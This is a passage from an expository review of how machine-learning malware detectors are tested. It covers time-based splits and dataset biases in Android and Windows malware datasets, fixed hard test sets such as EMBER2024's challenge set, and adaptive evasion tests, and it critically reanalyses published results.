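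Chow and colleagues traced part of the difference to malware families. In Transcendent, families absent from the 2014 training data steadily replaced the older ones, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. The researchers then examined five choices that could produce such differences and made a recommendation about each. They used the word "must" in every recommendation, but the strength of the evidence varies considerably.

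### Which date to use

An Android app can have several dates: when someone last modified its code file, when it appeared on a market, when VirusTotal first received it, and when AndroZoo downloaded it. Transcendent uses the code file's modification date, and APIGraph uses the VirusTotal date.

Chow and colleagues drew samples by code date from both the 2025 AndroZoo archive and a reconstruction of the archive as it stood when the Transcendent dataset was collected. For 2017 and 2018, the samples from the 2025 archive contained more malware from families already known in 2014 than the samples from the reconstruction did. Old malware had been added to the archive in the meantime, so the same sampling rule produced a different dataset.

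They also compared VirusTotal's dates with the upload dates of 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023, and found that they matched poorly. For the 2023 malware, VirusTotal's dates were no closer to the upload dates than random later dates were, even after the researchers allowed for delays. This seems to conflict with Kan and colleagues' finding that VirusTotal's "first seen" date always matched the code date in the 25,000 apps they checked. But Kan and colleagues used a different VirusTotal field, compared it with the code date rather than the upload date, and studied earlier years. Android's development tools released after 2016 also remove the code date by default.

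Chow and colleagues conclude that researchers must use publication dates to model a market's population. This is sound but nearly true by definition, since the population at a given moment depends on when apps appeared in the market. The experiments measured families and dates, not F1, so they don't show how much using the wrong date would change a detector's score.

### Lucky years

A time-based split can also favour a detector by chance, because some years resemble the year before more than others do. Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year, tested it on the next and repeated this for every pair of years. On Transcendent, three of the detectors had these AUTs:

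| Detector | 2014→2015 | 2015→2016 | 2016→2017 | 2017→2018 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |

MalScan, which analyses the calls between an app's functions, is the best of the three in the last pair of years and by far the worst in the first two. Researchers who tested only on 2018 data would have recommended it.

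The last column is the measure that Chow and colleagues propose, the average area under time or A-AUT. It consists of the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive splits:

A-AUT = (mean of AUT*ᵢ*, standard deviation of AUT*ᵢ*), where AUT*ᵢ* comes from training on period *i* and testing on the period that follows

Their results clearly support testing on several splits, but give less support to the claim that researchers must use A-AUT in particular. Four splits are too few to separate close competitors, and most of Drebin's lead over DeepDrebin comes from a single year. A-AUT also has the weakness that Ponte and colleagues identified, because each AUT ignores the number of files per period. A table of yearly results, which Chow and colleagues require only when detectors have similar A-AUTs, would always be useful.

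### App markets

The strongest evidence concerns where the apps come from. Chow and colleagues collected 15,000 goodware and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from other markets. From these they built training sets of 20,000 apps, half of them malicious, and test sets of 5,000 apps with 10% malware. The F1 scores of Drebin and HCC were:

| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
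|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from others | Same arrangement | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from others | Reverse arrangement | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Goodware from others, malware from Google Play | Reverse arrangement | 0.14 | 0.11 |
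| Goodware from others, malware from Google Play | Same arrangement | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The highest scores in the table come from datasets in which an app's market indicates whether it is malware. When the pairing of market and label is reversed, the scores fall below the 0.18 that a program would get by flagging every app. The detectors had evidently learned to treat the market as a sign of malware. MalScan was a partial exception, scoring 0.81 with goodware from Google Play and malware from elsewhere, slightly less than its 0.84 when both came from Google Play.

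The APIGraph dataset has a similar mix of sources to the one that produced the 0.90 and 0.94. Nearly all its goodware is from Google Play, while 82% of its malware is from VirusShare, a malware archive, and only 10% appeared on Google Play. Transcendent has a milder form of the same problem, with 95% of its goodware and 49% of its malware from Google Play.

The recommendation that goodware and malware must have the same mix of markets follows directly from these results. So does the recommendation to report each market separately, since a combined score mostly reflects the largest market. The experiment had too few apps to control for date, so if the apps from other markets are older or newer on average, some of the loss between markets may be due to drift.

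### The VirusTotal threshold

APIGraph counts an app as malware if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, and Transcendent requires four. Both exclude apps that at least one engine flags but that fall below the threshold. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flagged.

Chow and colleagues rebuilt both datasets with different thresholds and tested HCC on them. On APIGraph, its AUT was 0.84 with the original dataset, 0.83 at a threshold of four and 0.77 at two. The drop was larger over the last 18 months, from 0.84 to 0.79 at four and 0.68 at two. On Transcendent, AUT was 0.46 with the original dataset, 0.45 at a threshold of two and 0.50 at 15, and Chow and colleagues do not consider these differences statistically significant. Leaving out December 2016, which has only 75 apps, had about as large an effect, raising the original figure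 from 0.46 to 0.49.

Chow and colleagues conclude that researchers must use a threshold of two engines because it excludes the least malware. The scores don't establish this, because a low threshold admits both malware that is hard to recognise and harmless apps that two engines flagged by mistake, and either would lower F1. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, which found two to be the lowest threshold that gives stable labels, but stable labels can still be wrong. Reporting results at several thresholds would show how much the choice matters.

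The rebuilt versions of APIGraph also help explain the difference between the datasets. Chow and colleagues couldn't get VirusTotal dates for every app, so they sampled by code date, as Transcendent does. The version with a threshold of four uses the same kind of date and the same threshold as Transcendent, yet HCC still scored 0.83 on it. The source of the apps is therefore the most likely main cause of the difference. Rebuilding APIGraph with goodware and malware from the same markets would settle the question, but Chow and colleagues did not do this.

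### Dataset size

Neither dataset has a stated reason for its size. Chow and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a sample size, using Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. The first applies a standard margin-of-error formula to all apps together, and the second applies it to malware and goodware separately. The third keeps the malware from the second and adds goodware until there are nine benign apps for each malicious one.

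| Sampling method | Malware | Goodware | Drebin A-AUT | HCC A-AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apps together | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Each class separately | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Each class separately, then nine to one | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The first row shows that 206 malicious apps over three years, about six a month, are too few. But this experiment cannot isolate the effect of dataset size, because the class ratio changes too. The two larger datasets contain the same amount of malware, and the fall from 0.60 to 0.46 is in the direction that Kan and colleagues' third constraint implies for a test set with more goodware. Measuring the effect of size would require varying the number of apps at a fixed class ratio.

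The recommendation that a dataset must be statistically representative is reasonable in general, but the formula checks general properties such as file size and permissions, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out rare malware families. They also found that the share of malware in AndroZoo varies from month to month. They doubt that 10% is still the right share, but keep it for lack of a better figure. Of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed, 40 went against at least three of the five recommendations.

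### Datasets that cover a decade

Newer datasets follow drift for much longer. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected 1,008,381 AndroZoo apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four detectors on 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year as an ordinary test set. The best on that test set was LightGBM, a set of decision trees like the one in EMBER:

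| Test period | F1 | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 36% | 1.3% |

The detector misses nearly two-thirds of the later malware, while its false positive rate halves. A user would see fewer false alarms and might think the detector was improving.

The F1 scores are less reliable than the detection rates because the class ratio affects F1 but not the detection rate. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which breaks Kan and colleagues' third constraint, but could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. F1 fell sharply in 2017 and again in 2024, when malware made up a smaller share of the apps, so the changing class ratio may explain part of those falls. Chow and colleagues add that LAMDA does not resolve the biases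 they identified.

Drift varies over time and across malware families. In LAMDA, F1 was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and *HiGraph* (2025), which used 433,488 test apps spanning ten years, also reports a decline that is not continuous. In both datasets, many large families changed little from year to year, while a few changed abruptly.

Detectors that use features recorded while apps run also perform worse on newer apps. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) assembled 858,859 apps from the same years as LAMDA, each with features from its files, from a sandbox run and from the structure of its function calls. They trained only on apps from 2013. With file features, LightGBM's F1 was 0.92 for 2014, 0.40 for 2016–2017 and 0.36 for 2018–2025. With sandbox features, it was 0.85, 0.35 and 0.25. Combining feature types raised F1 in the last period to 0.48, about half of what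 the same approach achieved in 2014.

The ROC AUC for file features fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.84. The detector could still rank malicious apps above benign ones fairly well, so some of the lost F1 may come from a threshold that no longer suits the data. Kamol and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the detector every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps. Retraining helped a great deal, but the score with file features still fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.71 in the last period.

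### Windows programs and PDFs

There is less evidence about drift outside Android, and the effect there looks smaller. Kan and colleagues trained decision trees on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 files and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. The decline began in January 2018 and was partly by design, because Anderson and Roth had chosen harder malware for that year's release. A detector for malicious PDF files scored 0.97 over ten weeks, which may be too short for much to change.

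Files are harder to date on Windows, which has no central market that records when a program appeared. Ponte and colleagues' best detector fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022, but they had to rely on the dates inside the files, which malware authors can forge. They considered using VirusTotal's submission dates, but 45% of those they obtained were later than the date the dataset's creator collected the files. *LFreeDA* (2025) describes a test on malware from successive months, but its benign files have no dates, so the test is valid only if benign software stays roughly the same. It cannot detect false positives caused by new kinds of benign software.

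### Drift and deliberate evasion

Malware changes both to evade detection and for other reasons. Either kind of change can lower a detector's score on a time-based split, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, describe how Airpush, a family that pushes unwanted adverts, changed the way it runs in the background after Android 8.0 restricted such activity, as any developer might have had to do. Haque and colleagues give the example of SoumniBot, a trojan that disguises the file describing its components so that analysts and detectors have trouble reading it.

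Even the deliberate evasion in these datasets was aimed at detectors other than the ones being tested. Malware writers in 2016 may have been trying to evade that year's antivirus products, but they had no access to the copy of Drebin that Kan and colleagues trained on 2014 apps. Zheng and colleagues draw this distinction in their threat model, which states what an attacker knows and can do. They study changes that malware writers make without knowledge of the detector, and exclude attacks that use such knowledge.

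Kan and colleagues call attacks on a detector "artificially induced worst-case concept drift". In the terms of the previous section, a time-based split measures ordinary detection on a later distribution, and worst-case detection on the same files cannot be higher. LightGBM's 36% on the later LAMDA apps is therefore the most it would catch if malware writers could adapt those apps to evade it. A detector that barely declines over time may still be easy to evade. The PDF detector's 0.97 doesn't show whether it is, because nobody in the experiment was trying to get a file past it.

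## Fixed test sets of unfamiliar and evasive malware

A time-based split tests a detector on whatever malware appeared in the later period. Researchers also build test sets from files they expect to be difficult, such as malware from families missing from the training data, programs with disguised code, or files that commercial products missed. These sets are fixed, so every detector is tested on the same files. The results show how much a detector's score depends on familiar malware, but they are also affected by how the researchers chose the files.

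### Splits with no shared families

Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, made harder tests by controlling which families a detector trains on. They took 184 malware families with 10,000 files each, and goodware from EMBER. They trained a separate copy of MalConv on each family and measured the share of each other family that it detected. Then they searched for sets of ten training families and ten different test families in which these detection rates were all close to a target: 90% for an easy split, 50% for a medium one and 25% for a hard one.

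They tested four detectors on the results. One looks for short byte sequences, two are versions of MalConv, and XGBoost is a set of decision trees that uses the EMBER features. Their accuracy in per cent was:

| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte sequences | 94.9 | 79.5 | 66.1 | 58.5 |
| MalConv | 91.1 | 85.9 | 63.8 | 44.7 |
| MalConvGCT | 93.3 | 83.4 | 61.5 | 33.5 |
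| XGBoost | 99.6 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 72.8 |

XGBoost scored 99% on the easy split after training on only ten families, so the small number of families doesn't explain its fall to 73% on the hard split. Its score fell because the test families in the hard split resemble the training families less closely. The lowest figures in the table are odd for accuracy scores, because the size of the test sets implies that half the files are benign, and a program that labelled every file benign would then score 50%. Patel and colleagues call the figures accuracy, but some may be detection rates.

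They used MalConv to choose the families because choosing them with XGBoost would have concentrated the test on XGBoost's particular weaknesses, and another detector might have looked better only because it makes different mistakes. XGBoost also did badly, which suggests that some families are hard to recognise from others whatever the method. But the two versions of MalConv lost 46 and 60 points between the ordinary and hard splits, while the other two detectors lost 27 and 36. The hard split is therefore probably biased against MalConv and is a poor basis for comparing it with the others.

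A test can also be too hard to be useful, because a test that every detector fails cannot show which one is better. When Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the ten families that generalised worst, it caught nearly all the malware from those ten and almost none from the rest.

### TRITIUM and INFERNO

Two small collections, TRITIUM and INFERNO, come from outside the usual datasets. In *Rapidrift*, Manikandaraja, Aaby and Pitropakis (2023) took the malware for TRITIUM from MalwareBazaar, a public source of malware samples. The main part of TRITIUM has 12,471 malicious files from 22 families and 10,785 benign files. INFERNO has about 1,430 malicious files and about 1,430 benign ones. Its malware comes from tools that both attackers and professional security testers use to produce customised programs.

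Manikandaraja and colleagues tested detectors trained on EMBER, SOREL-20M and BODMAS. BODMAS holds 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, with a family label for each malicious file. The detection rates at a 0.1% false positive rate, worked out from the published F1 scores and counts of missed files, were:

| Training data | TRITIUM malware from families not in BODMAS | INFERNO |
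|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 83% | 92% |
| SOREL-20M | 69% | 92% |
| BODMAS | 67% | 83% |

The detector with the oldest training data did best on the new families in TRITIUM, and the one trained on about 20 million files did little better than the one trained on BODMAS. However, the EMBER and SOREL-20M detectors may have trained on some of these families. Manikandaraja and colleagues removed the families that appear in BODMAS but could not do the same for EMBER and SOREL-20M, which lack accurate family labels. INFERNO doesn't have this problem, and the BODMAS detector came last there too.

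The AUC values in *Rapidrift* are not comparable with those in most other papers. *Rapidrift* reports an AUC of 0.9605 for the EMBER detector on INFERNO, which is exactly the average of the detector's detection rate and the share of goodware it let through at one threshold. An ordinary ROC AUC covers all thresholds.

### The Porto transfer study

Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*. They trained one group of detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, and a second group on both of these and ERMDS, a collection of about 107,000 files from 2022 built to test detectors on obfuscated malware. Obfuscation disguises a program's code without changing what it does. ERMDS includes files obfuscated in the source code, in the finished program, or with packers, which compress or encrypt a program until it runs.

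The study adapts a method from *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features* (Choudhary, Pawar and Haribhakta, 2025). It reduces the 2,381 EMBER feature values to between 128 and 384, trains two models of the same type on separate halves of the data and combines their scores. Vieira and colleagues trained 24 such pairs on each training set. For both training sets, the pair that did best on the ordinary test set used LightGBM with 384 features. The table gives the ROC AUC of these two pairs, then their detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, all in per cent.

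| Test files | Trained on EMBER and BODMAS | Trained on EMBER, BODMAS and ERMDS |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training datasets | 99.84 / 97.50 / 91.25 | 99.82 / 96.90 / 89.61 |
| TRITIUM | 99.79 / 96.28 / 81.10 | 99.76 / 95.96 / 77.54 |
| INFERNO | 97.72 / 86.47 / 81.91 | 98.40 / 86.18 / 45.15 |
| SOREL-20M | 94.92 / 35.46 / 14.78 | 65.42 / 6.04 / 0.19 |
| ERMDS | 55.03 / 9.36 / 2.97 | no separate result |

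The detector trained without ERMDS caught 97.5% of the malware in its own test set at a 1% false positive rate, but only 35% in SOREL-20M and 9% in ERMDS. Its ROC AUC on SOREL-20M was 94.92%, which would look respectable by itself even though the detector missed nearly two-thirds of the malware there.

On ERMDS, the detector's ROC AUC was close to the 50% that guessing would give, yet its F1 was 83.73%. Most ERMDS files are malicious, so flagging every file gives a high F1. Vieira and colleagues list 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files, but they seem to have swapped the classes, since Choudhary and colleagues count 86,685 malicious and 30,455 benign. With the classes swapped back, flagging every file would give an F1 of 83.5%, almost the same as the detector's.

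The INFERNO results at a 0.1% false positive rate are too noisy to compare. With about 1,430 benign files, that rate allows only one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two benign files. This may be why adding ERMDS appears to cut detection from 82% to 45% while the ROC AUC rises slightly.

Change over time doesn't fit the poor result on SOREL-20M, though Vieira and colleagues partly blame it for the results on both SOREL-20M and ERMDS. By the dates in their dataset table, SOREL-20M ends in April 2019, before BODMAS begins, and the detector did much better on the TRITIUM files, which date from 2022. SOREL-20M isn't inherently hard, because a detector trained on its earlier files reaches a ROC AUC of about 0.998 on its later ones. Its files were unfamiliar to the Porto detector for reasons other than age, such as where they came from and how the dataset's creators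 selected them.

The ordinary test set was also a poor guide to which detector would transfer best. Among the pairs trained without ERMDS, the best on SOREL-20M was Extra Trees, another method based on decision trees, which caught 54.64% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. This figure is somewhat optimistic because Vieira and colleagues picked the best of 24 pairs after seeing their SOREL-20M scores, which somebody choosing a detector before deployment would not have.

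### The effect of training on obfuscated files

Vieira and colleagues do not report how the second group did on ERMDS alone, but its score on the combined test set implies a large improvement. If they divided the data roughly as Choudhary and colleagues did, about 12% of the malicious test files came from ERMDS. LightGBM missed 3.1% of all malicious test files at a 1% false positive rate. Even if all of those missed files came from ERMDS, LightGBM would have caught more than 70% of the ERMDS malware. The comparison with the earlier 9% is approximate, because the 1% false positive rate now covers goodware from all three datasets, and the rate on ERMDS goodware alone could be higher.

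This improvement is unsurprising. A detector learns which feature values go with malware, and obfuscation changes many of those values. Once the training data includes obfuscated examples, the trees can learn what distinguishes malicious from benign files in that collection.

The same training reduced detection on SOREL-20M from 35% to 6%. Vieira and colleagues suggest that ERMDS has a different distribution from the other datasets, and that adding its files makes each class more varied and narrows the gap between malware and goodware. If, for example, most malware in ERMDS were compressed and most of its goodware weren't, trees trained on it would treat compression as stronger evidence of malware and might flag many harmless compressed programs elsewhere.

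The detector may also have learned to recognise ERMDS itself, much as the Android detectors in the previous section learned to recognise app markets. Nearly three-quarters of ERMDS is malware, compared with about half of the other training data, so the detector would treat any sign that a file came from ERMDS as evidence of malware. Such a sign could come from the software that extracts the features. The security company CrowdStrike, one of whose researchers helped to create EMBER2024, warns in *EMBER2024: Advancing the Training of Cybersecurity ML Models Against Evasive Malware* (2025) that newer versions of the library used to extract the 2018 EMBER features may produce different values. The Porto experiment cannot separate these explanations. Adding only the malware or only the goodware from ERMDS, with all features extracted again by the same software, would help to separate them.

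The damage also depended on the detector and the test set. After training with ERMDS, the best detector on SOREL-20M was an XGBoost model with a different feature-reduction method. It had a ROC AUC of 84.76% and caught 25.40% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6.04% for LightGBM. On TRITIUM, LightGBM's detection rate at 1% false positives fell by only 0.3 points. Training on obfuscated files doesn't necessarily make a detector worse on other data, but LightGBM scored well on the combined test set even though it had become worse on SOREL-20M.

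### How EMBER2024 selects its challenge files

The datasets above are difficult because of their source or the tools that produced them. EMBER2024 instead selects files that existing products failed to detect. Its 3.2 million files first reached VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's antivirus verdicts within 24 hours of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. They labeled the files using the later verdicts, after making sure that every file they suspected was benign had been rescanned at least 30 days after submission.

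The ordinary part of the dataset has 50,500 files, half of them malicious, from each of 64 weeks (52 for training and 12 for testing). Joyce and colleagues left out any file that closely resembled one they had already chosen from the same week, so that near-duplicates would not inflate the scores.

The challenge set contains 6,315 files that no engine flagged in the first scan but that later met the dataset's definition of malware. It leaves more room for improvement than earlier benchmarks. The baseline detector for the first EMBER release had a ROC AUC of 0.99911. The 2018 EMBER release and SOREL-20M included malware meant to be harder to detect, but their baselines still scored 0.996 and 0.998.

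EMBER2024 can also be used to test detectors on new malware families. Its test set includes 2,709 files from 75 families that have at least ten files each and do not occur in the training set. These files make up only 0.9% of the malicious test files, so a detector that missed all of them would lower its overall detection rate by less than one percentage point. By contrast, twelve large families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets combined.

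### How hard the challenge files are

Joyce and colleagues combined each group of malicious files with the same 303,000 benign files from the test set. A LightGBM detector trained on all six file formats had these results:

| Malicious files | Number | Share of files tested | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| 75 new families | 2,709 | 0.9% | not reported | 0.8992 |
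| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The fall in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 overstates how much harder the challenge files are to detect, because PR AUC also depends on the share of malware in the test set. At a 1% false positive rate, this detector's precision on ordinary malware would fall from 99% to 66% if malware made up 2% of the test files instead of half.

The results on new families help show how much the class ratio matters. These families make up an even smaller share of the files tested than the challenge files do, which lowers PR AUC, yet the detector scored 0.8992. If the challenge files were as easy to detect, their larger share would have made the score at least as high. The detector scored 0.33 lower on them, so they must be harder to detect. Assuming that ordinary malware is no harder to detect than malware from new families, the class ratio accounts for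 less than a quarter of the total fall in PR AUC.

ROC AUC is the better measure of how much the change of malware alone affected the ranking, because it doesn't depend on the class ratio and the benign files were the same. The chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores below a randomly chosen benign one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. ROC AUC doesn't show how many alarms would be false, however, and Joyce and colleagues consider it misleading here because of the class imbalance.

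Neither figure shows how many challenge files the detector would catch in use. Calculating that would require a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which Joyce and colleagues report for the ordinary test set but not for the challenge set.

The class ratio also makes file formats hard to compare. The next table shows detectors that Joyce and colleagues trained separately for each format. The malware shares are calculated from the researchers' file counts.

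| Format | Malware share in challenge test | ROC AUC, ordinary test | ROC AUC, challenge | PR AUC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows | 1.8% | 0.9984 | 0.9689 | 0.6646 |
| 64-bit Windows | 1.3% | 0.9989 | 0.9503 | 0.4651 |
| .NET (Windows) | 2.6% | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 0.8539 |
| Android apps | 1.1% | 0.9868 | 0.9101 | 0.2374 |
| Linux programs | 11.4% | 0.9933 | 0.9311 | 0.6008 |
| PDF | 11.8% | 0.9912 | 0.9066 | 0.7841 |

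PDFs have the second-highest PR AUC on the challenge set but the lowest ROC AUC. Their PR AUC is high partly because malware makes up a much larger share of the PDFs tested. The Android result may be unstable because it is based on only 256 malicious apps. On the same apps, the detector trained on all formats had a lower ROC AUC (0.8700) than the Android detector, but its PR AUC (0.7644) was more than three times as high. When malware is this rare, a few benign files at the top of the ranking can greatly reduce PR AUC.

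### The dates of the challenge files

Joyce and colleagues drew the challenge set from all 64 weeks to make it as large as possible, but 52 of those weeks belong to the training period, so it isn't a test on future malware. If the files are spread evenly, about four-fifths of them are no newer than the training data. The training set could also contain their close relatives, because the check for near-duplicates compared only files from the same week. The overlap in time and any such relatives make the challenge set easier than a similar set made up entirely of later files. A detector might therefore do worse if it had to classify these files when they first appeared.

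The malicious challenge files come from all 64 weeks, while the benign files tested with them come from only the last twelve. This second mismatch in dates breaks the rule that goodware and malware should date from the same period, and it could raise or lower the scores. Reporting results separately for the challenge files from the last twelve weeks would avoid both problems, but would leave only about 1,200 files if they are spread evenly.

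### Malware that these sets leave out

A file enters the challenge set only if antivirus engines eventually recognise it. Malware that no engine ever caught may instead be among the 303,000 benign test files, where correctly flagging it would count as a false positive. The test data omits malware that only one to four unrelated engines later flag and malware that nobody submits to VirusTotal. The challenge set therefore represents malware that was hard to detect at first but became easier within a few months.

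The selection rule also prevents a fair comparison with antivirus products. The challenge set includes only files that every engine missed in the first scan, so the engines' initial detection rate on it is zero. A research detector that catches some of these files isn't necessarily better than the products, because nobody has selected a matching set of files that the detector missed and the products caught. Patel and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by using a separate model to choose the families.

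The challenge set also does not show how a detector would perform against an attacker who responds to it. The people who wrote these files, like those who wrote the newer malware in time-based splits, may have been trying to evade antivirus products, but not the LightGBM detector that Joyce and colleagues trained. The same is true of the obfuscated files in ERMDS and the customised programs in INFERNO, so worst-case detection on any of these sets could be much lower than the published scores.

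### How a public hard set ages

A hard test set becomes less informative once developers can train on it. ERMDS came out in 2023 as a test of robustness to obfuscation. By 2025, Choudhary and colleagues were using 80% of the ERMDS files that remained after cleaning to train and tune their detectors. They put the other 20% into a combined test set, on which they reported 97.52% accuracy. ERMDS made up only 8.5% of that test set, and its files came from the same collection as the training examples. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the detector handles obfuscation it has not already encountered.

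Very few training examples may be enough to make a malware family easy to detect. In *Rapidrift*, the detector trained on BODMAS missed 486 of the 511 TRITIUM files from the Guloader family. When Manikandaraja and colleagues added one Guloader file to its training data, the number missed fell to 351. It fell to 143 with three files and to zero with ten. The number of files needed varied with which ones they picked, and about a quarter of the tested files had digital fingerprints similar to one another. A developer who trained on a handful of files from a public test set could therefore raise the score on the rest without making the detector better at recognising other new families.

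Developers can also tune a detector to a test set without training on it, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Part of that version's lead will come from luck or from features of those particular files. Choosing the best of 24 pairs for SOREL-20M introduced this problem in a single round, and the problem grows as more researchers use the same set and publish only their improvements.

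The EMBER2024 challenge set was out of date for testing commercial products when it was released. At least five unrelated engines already detected each of its 6,315 files, and the dataset includes the files' hashes. A product could now catch them all with a blocklist, so a high score would not show that it could have caught them when they were new.

Joyce and colleagues released the code they used to build EMBER2024, which others could use to assemble a fresh challenge set from later files. This requires access to VirusTotal, and Patel and colleagues say a licence to download files costs $400,000 a year. Scores on different sets are also hard to compare, because the mix of files people submit to VirusTotal may differ from one period to another, as CrowdStrike cautions. If a new detector scores higher on a 2026 challenge set than an old one did on the 2024 set, the newer files may simply be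 easier. Testing both detectors on both sets would help show whether the new detector is better or the newer files are easier, provided that neither detector had trained on the files.

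## Controlled tests with adaptive variants

In an adaptive test, the evaluator takes malware that a detector catches and searches for modified versions that the same detector labels benign. The share of this malware that the detector still flags, its detection under attack, is only an upper bound on worst-case detection. The gap between the two depends heavily on what the evaluator lets the attacker know and do.

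### Setting up the test

The evaluator first chooses a detector and an operating point, because a detection rate under attack is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. According to *DeepTrust* (2025), one track of an Android malware competition at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning admitted only detectors with a false positive rate of at most 1% and ranked them by their detection rate on modified apps.

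The evaluator then writes down the threat model: what the attacker knows about the detector, which changes the attacker may make to a file, and what the detector returns for each query (one submission of a file). The budget limits the attack, for example by capping the number of bytes changed or the number of queries.

The variants also have to work, because a broken program does no harm even if it evades detection. Evaluators often don't run every variant, and rely instead on kinds of changes that should leave a program's behaviour intact. Herzog and colleagues used records from earlier research to calculate how each change would affect an app's features, without building the modified apps, so the validity of their variants depends on that research. Checking that variants work is important because published attack software can be unreliable. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family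 and Type* reports recurring trouble getting such software to function reliably.

Finally, the evaluator plots the detection rate against the budget. The curve starts at the ordinary detection rate, where the attacker changes nothing. A true worst-case curve cannot rise, because an attacker with a larger budget can use less of it. If a measured curve rises, the search has missed some evasive variants.

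### What each kind of access can show

Adaptive tests differ most in how much the attacker can see of the target detector. A transfer test lets the attacker see the least, because the evaluator makes the variants against another detector and then tries them on the target.

| Access to the target | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the detector | Someone with a copy of the detector can evade it | Good evidence of robustness, but only to this search and these changes |
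| Scores only | Someone who can see scores can evade it within the query budget | A better search or inside knowledge might still succeed |
| Labels only | Someone who sees only the verdicts can evade it | Weak evidence, because each query reveals so little |
| None (transfer) | An attacker needs no contact with the target | Very weak evidence, because nothing adapted the variants to the target |

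Herzog and colleagues ran five attackers against the same Android detectors, allowing each to add up to 100 pieces of code. The table gives the average attack success rate, which is the share of previously detected malware that the attacker got labelled benign. It leaves out the monotone detectors, which attackers cannot evade by adding code.

| What the attacker could see | Average success |
|---|---|
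| Labels | 62.3% |
| Labels and the type of features | 82.8% |
| Scores and the type of features, first search method | 61.3% |
| Scores and the type of features, second search method | 89.5% |
| Everything | 96.4% |

Attackers with more access usually did better, but one who could see scores did worse than one who saw only labels and chose additions at random. The quality of the search mattered as much as the information. Against DeepDrebin, the weaker score-based search succeeded 30.2% of the time, the better one 99.4%, and the full-knowledge attacker 100%. An evaluator who ran only the weaker search would have concluded that DeepDrebin still caught about 70% of the malware it had caught before, but the full-knowledge attacker could make all of it evade detection.

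The labels-only results also suggest that attackers may not need a copy of the detector, which weakens the common reassurance that they rarely have one. However, 100 additions is a generous budget, which Herzog and colleagues describe as a stress test, and their labels-only attacker ignored some of the limits that keep a modified app realistic.

### Thirty detectors under the same attacks

Published robustness figures are hard to compare because studies use different training data and attack setups. EXE-Bench, released in July 2026, removes much of this variation. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same 80% of about 750,000 EMBER files. One is the standard set of decision trees on EMBER features. Five are neural networks that read bytes, including MalConv and ResNet18, an image classifier that treats each program as a greyscale picture. The other 24 are certifiable versions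 of four of these networks.

Each detector receives four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Held-out performance** is the F1 score on a random tenth of the EMBER files.
- **Performance over time** is the F1 score on files dated 2019 to 2022, averaged over ten periods and weighted by the number of files in each.
- **Robustness** summarises detection under attack across a range of budgets.
- **Speed** is *e*^(−*t*), where *t* is the average time in seconds to check a file without a graphics processor.

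The overall score is the plain average of the four.

For the robustness score, Ponte and colleagues chose 5,000 programs from the EMBER test set, leaving out packed ones because modifying them could corrupt them. They ran three published attacks, each with access only to the detector's scores and a limit of 500 queries. They measured the size of a change by the number of bytes inserted or replaced, which ranged from small edits to several megabytes. They also tested every variant, successful or not, on all the other detectors.

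If DR(ε) is the share of variants still detected at a budget of ε bytes, and ε_max is the largest change in the whole experiment, then the score is the normalised area under the detection curve:

*R* = (1 ÷ ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to ε_max

A score of 0.18 therefore means that the curve's average height is 18%. It doesn't mean that the detector catches 18% of variants at any particular budget. Because the horizontal axis runs to megabytes, large changes account for nearly all of the area. Suppose that the largest change is 4 million bytes and two hypothetical detectors perform as follows:

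| Detector | Detection up to 100,000 bytes | Detection beyond that | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 0.22 |
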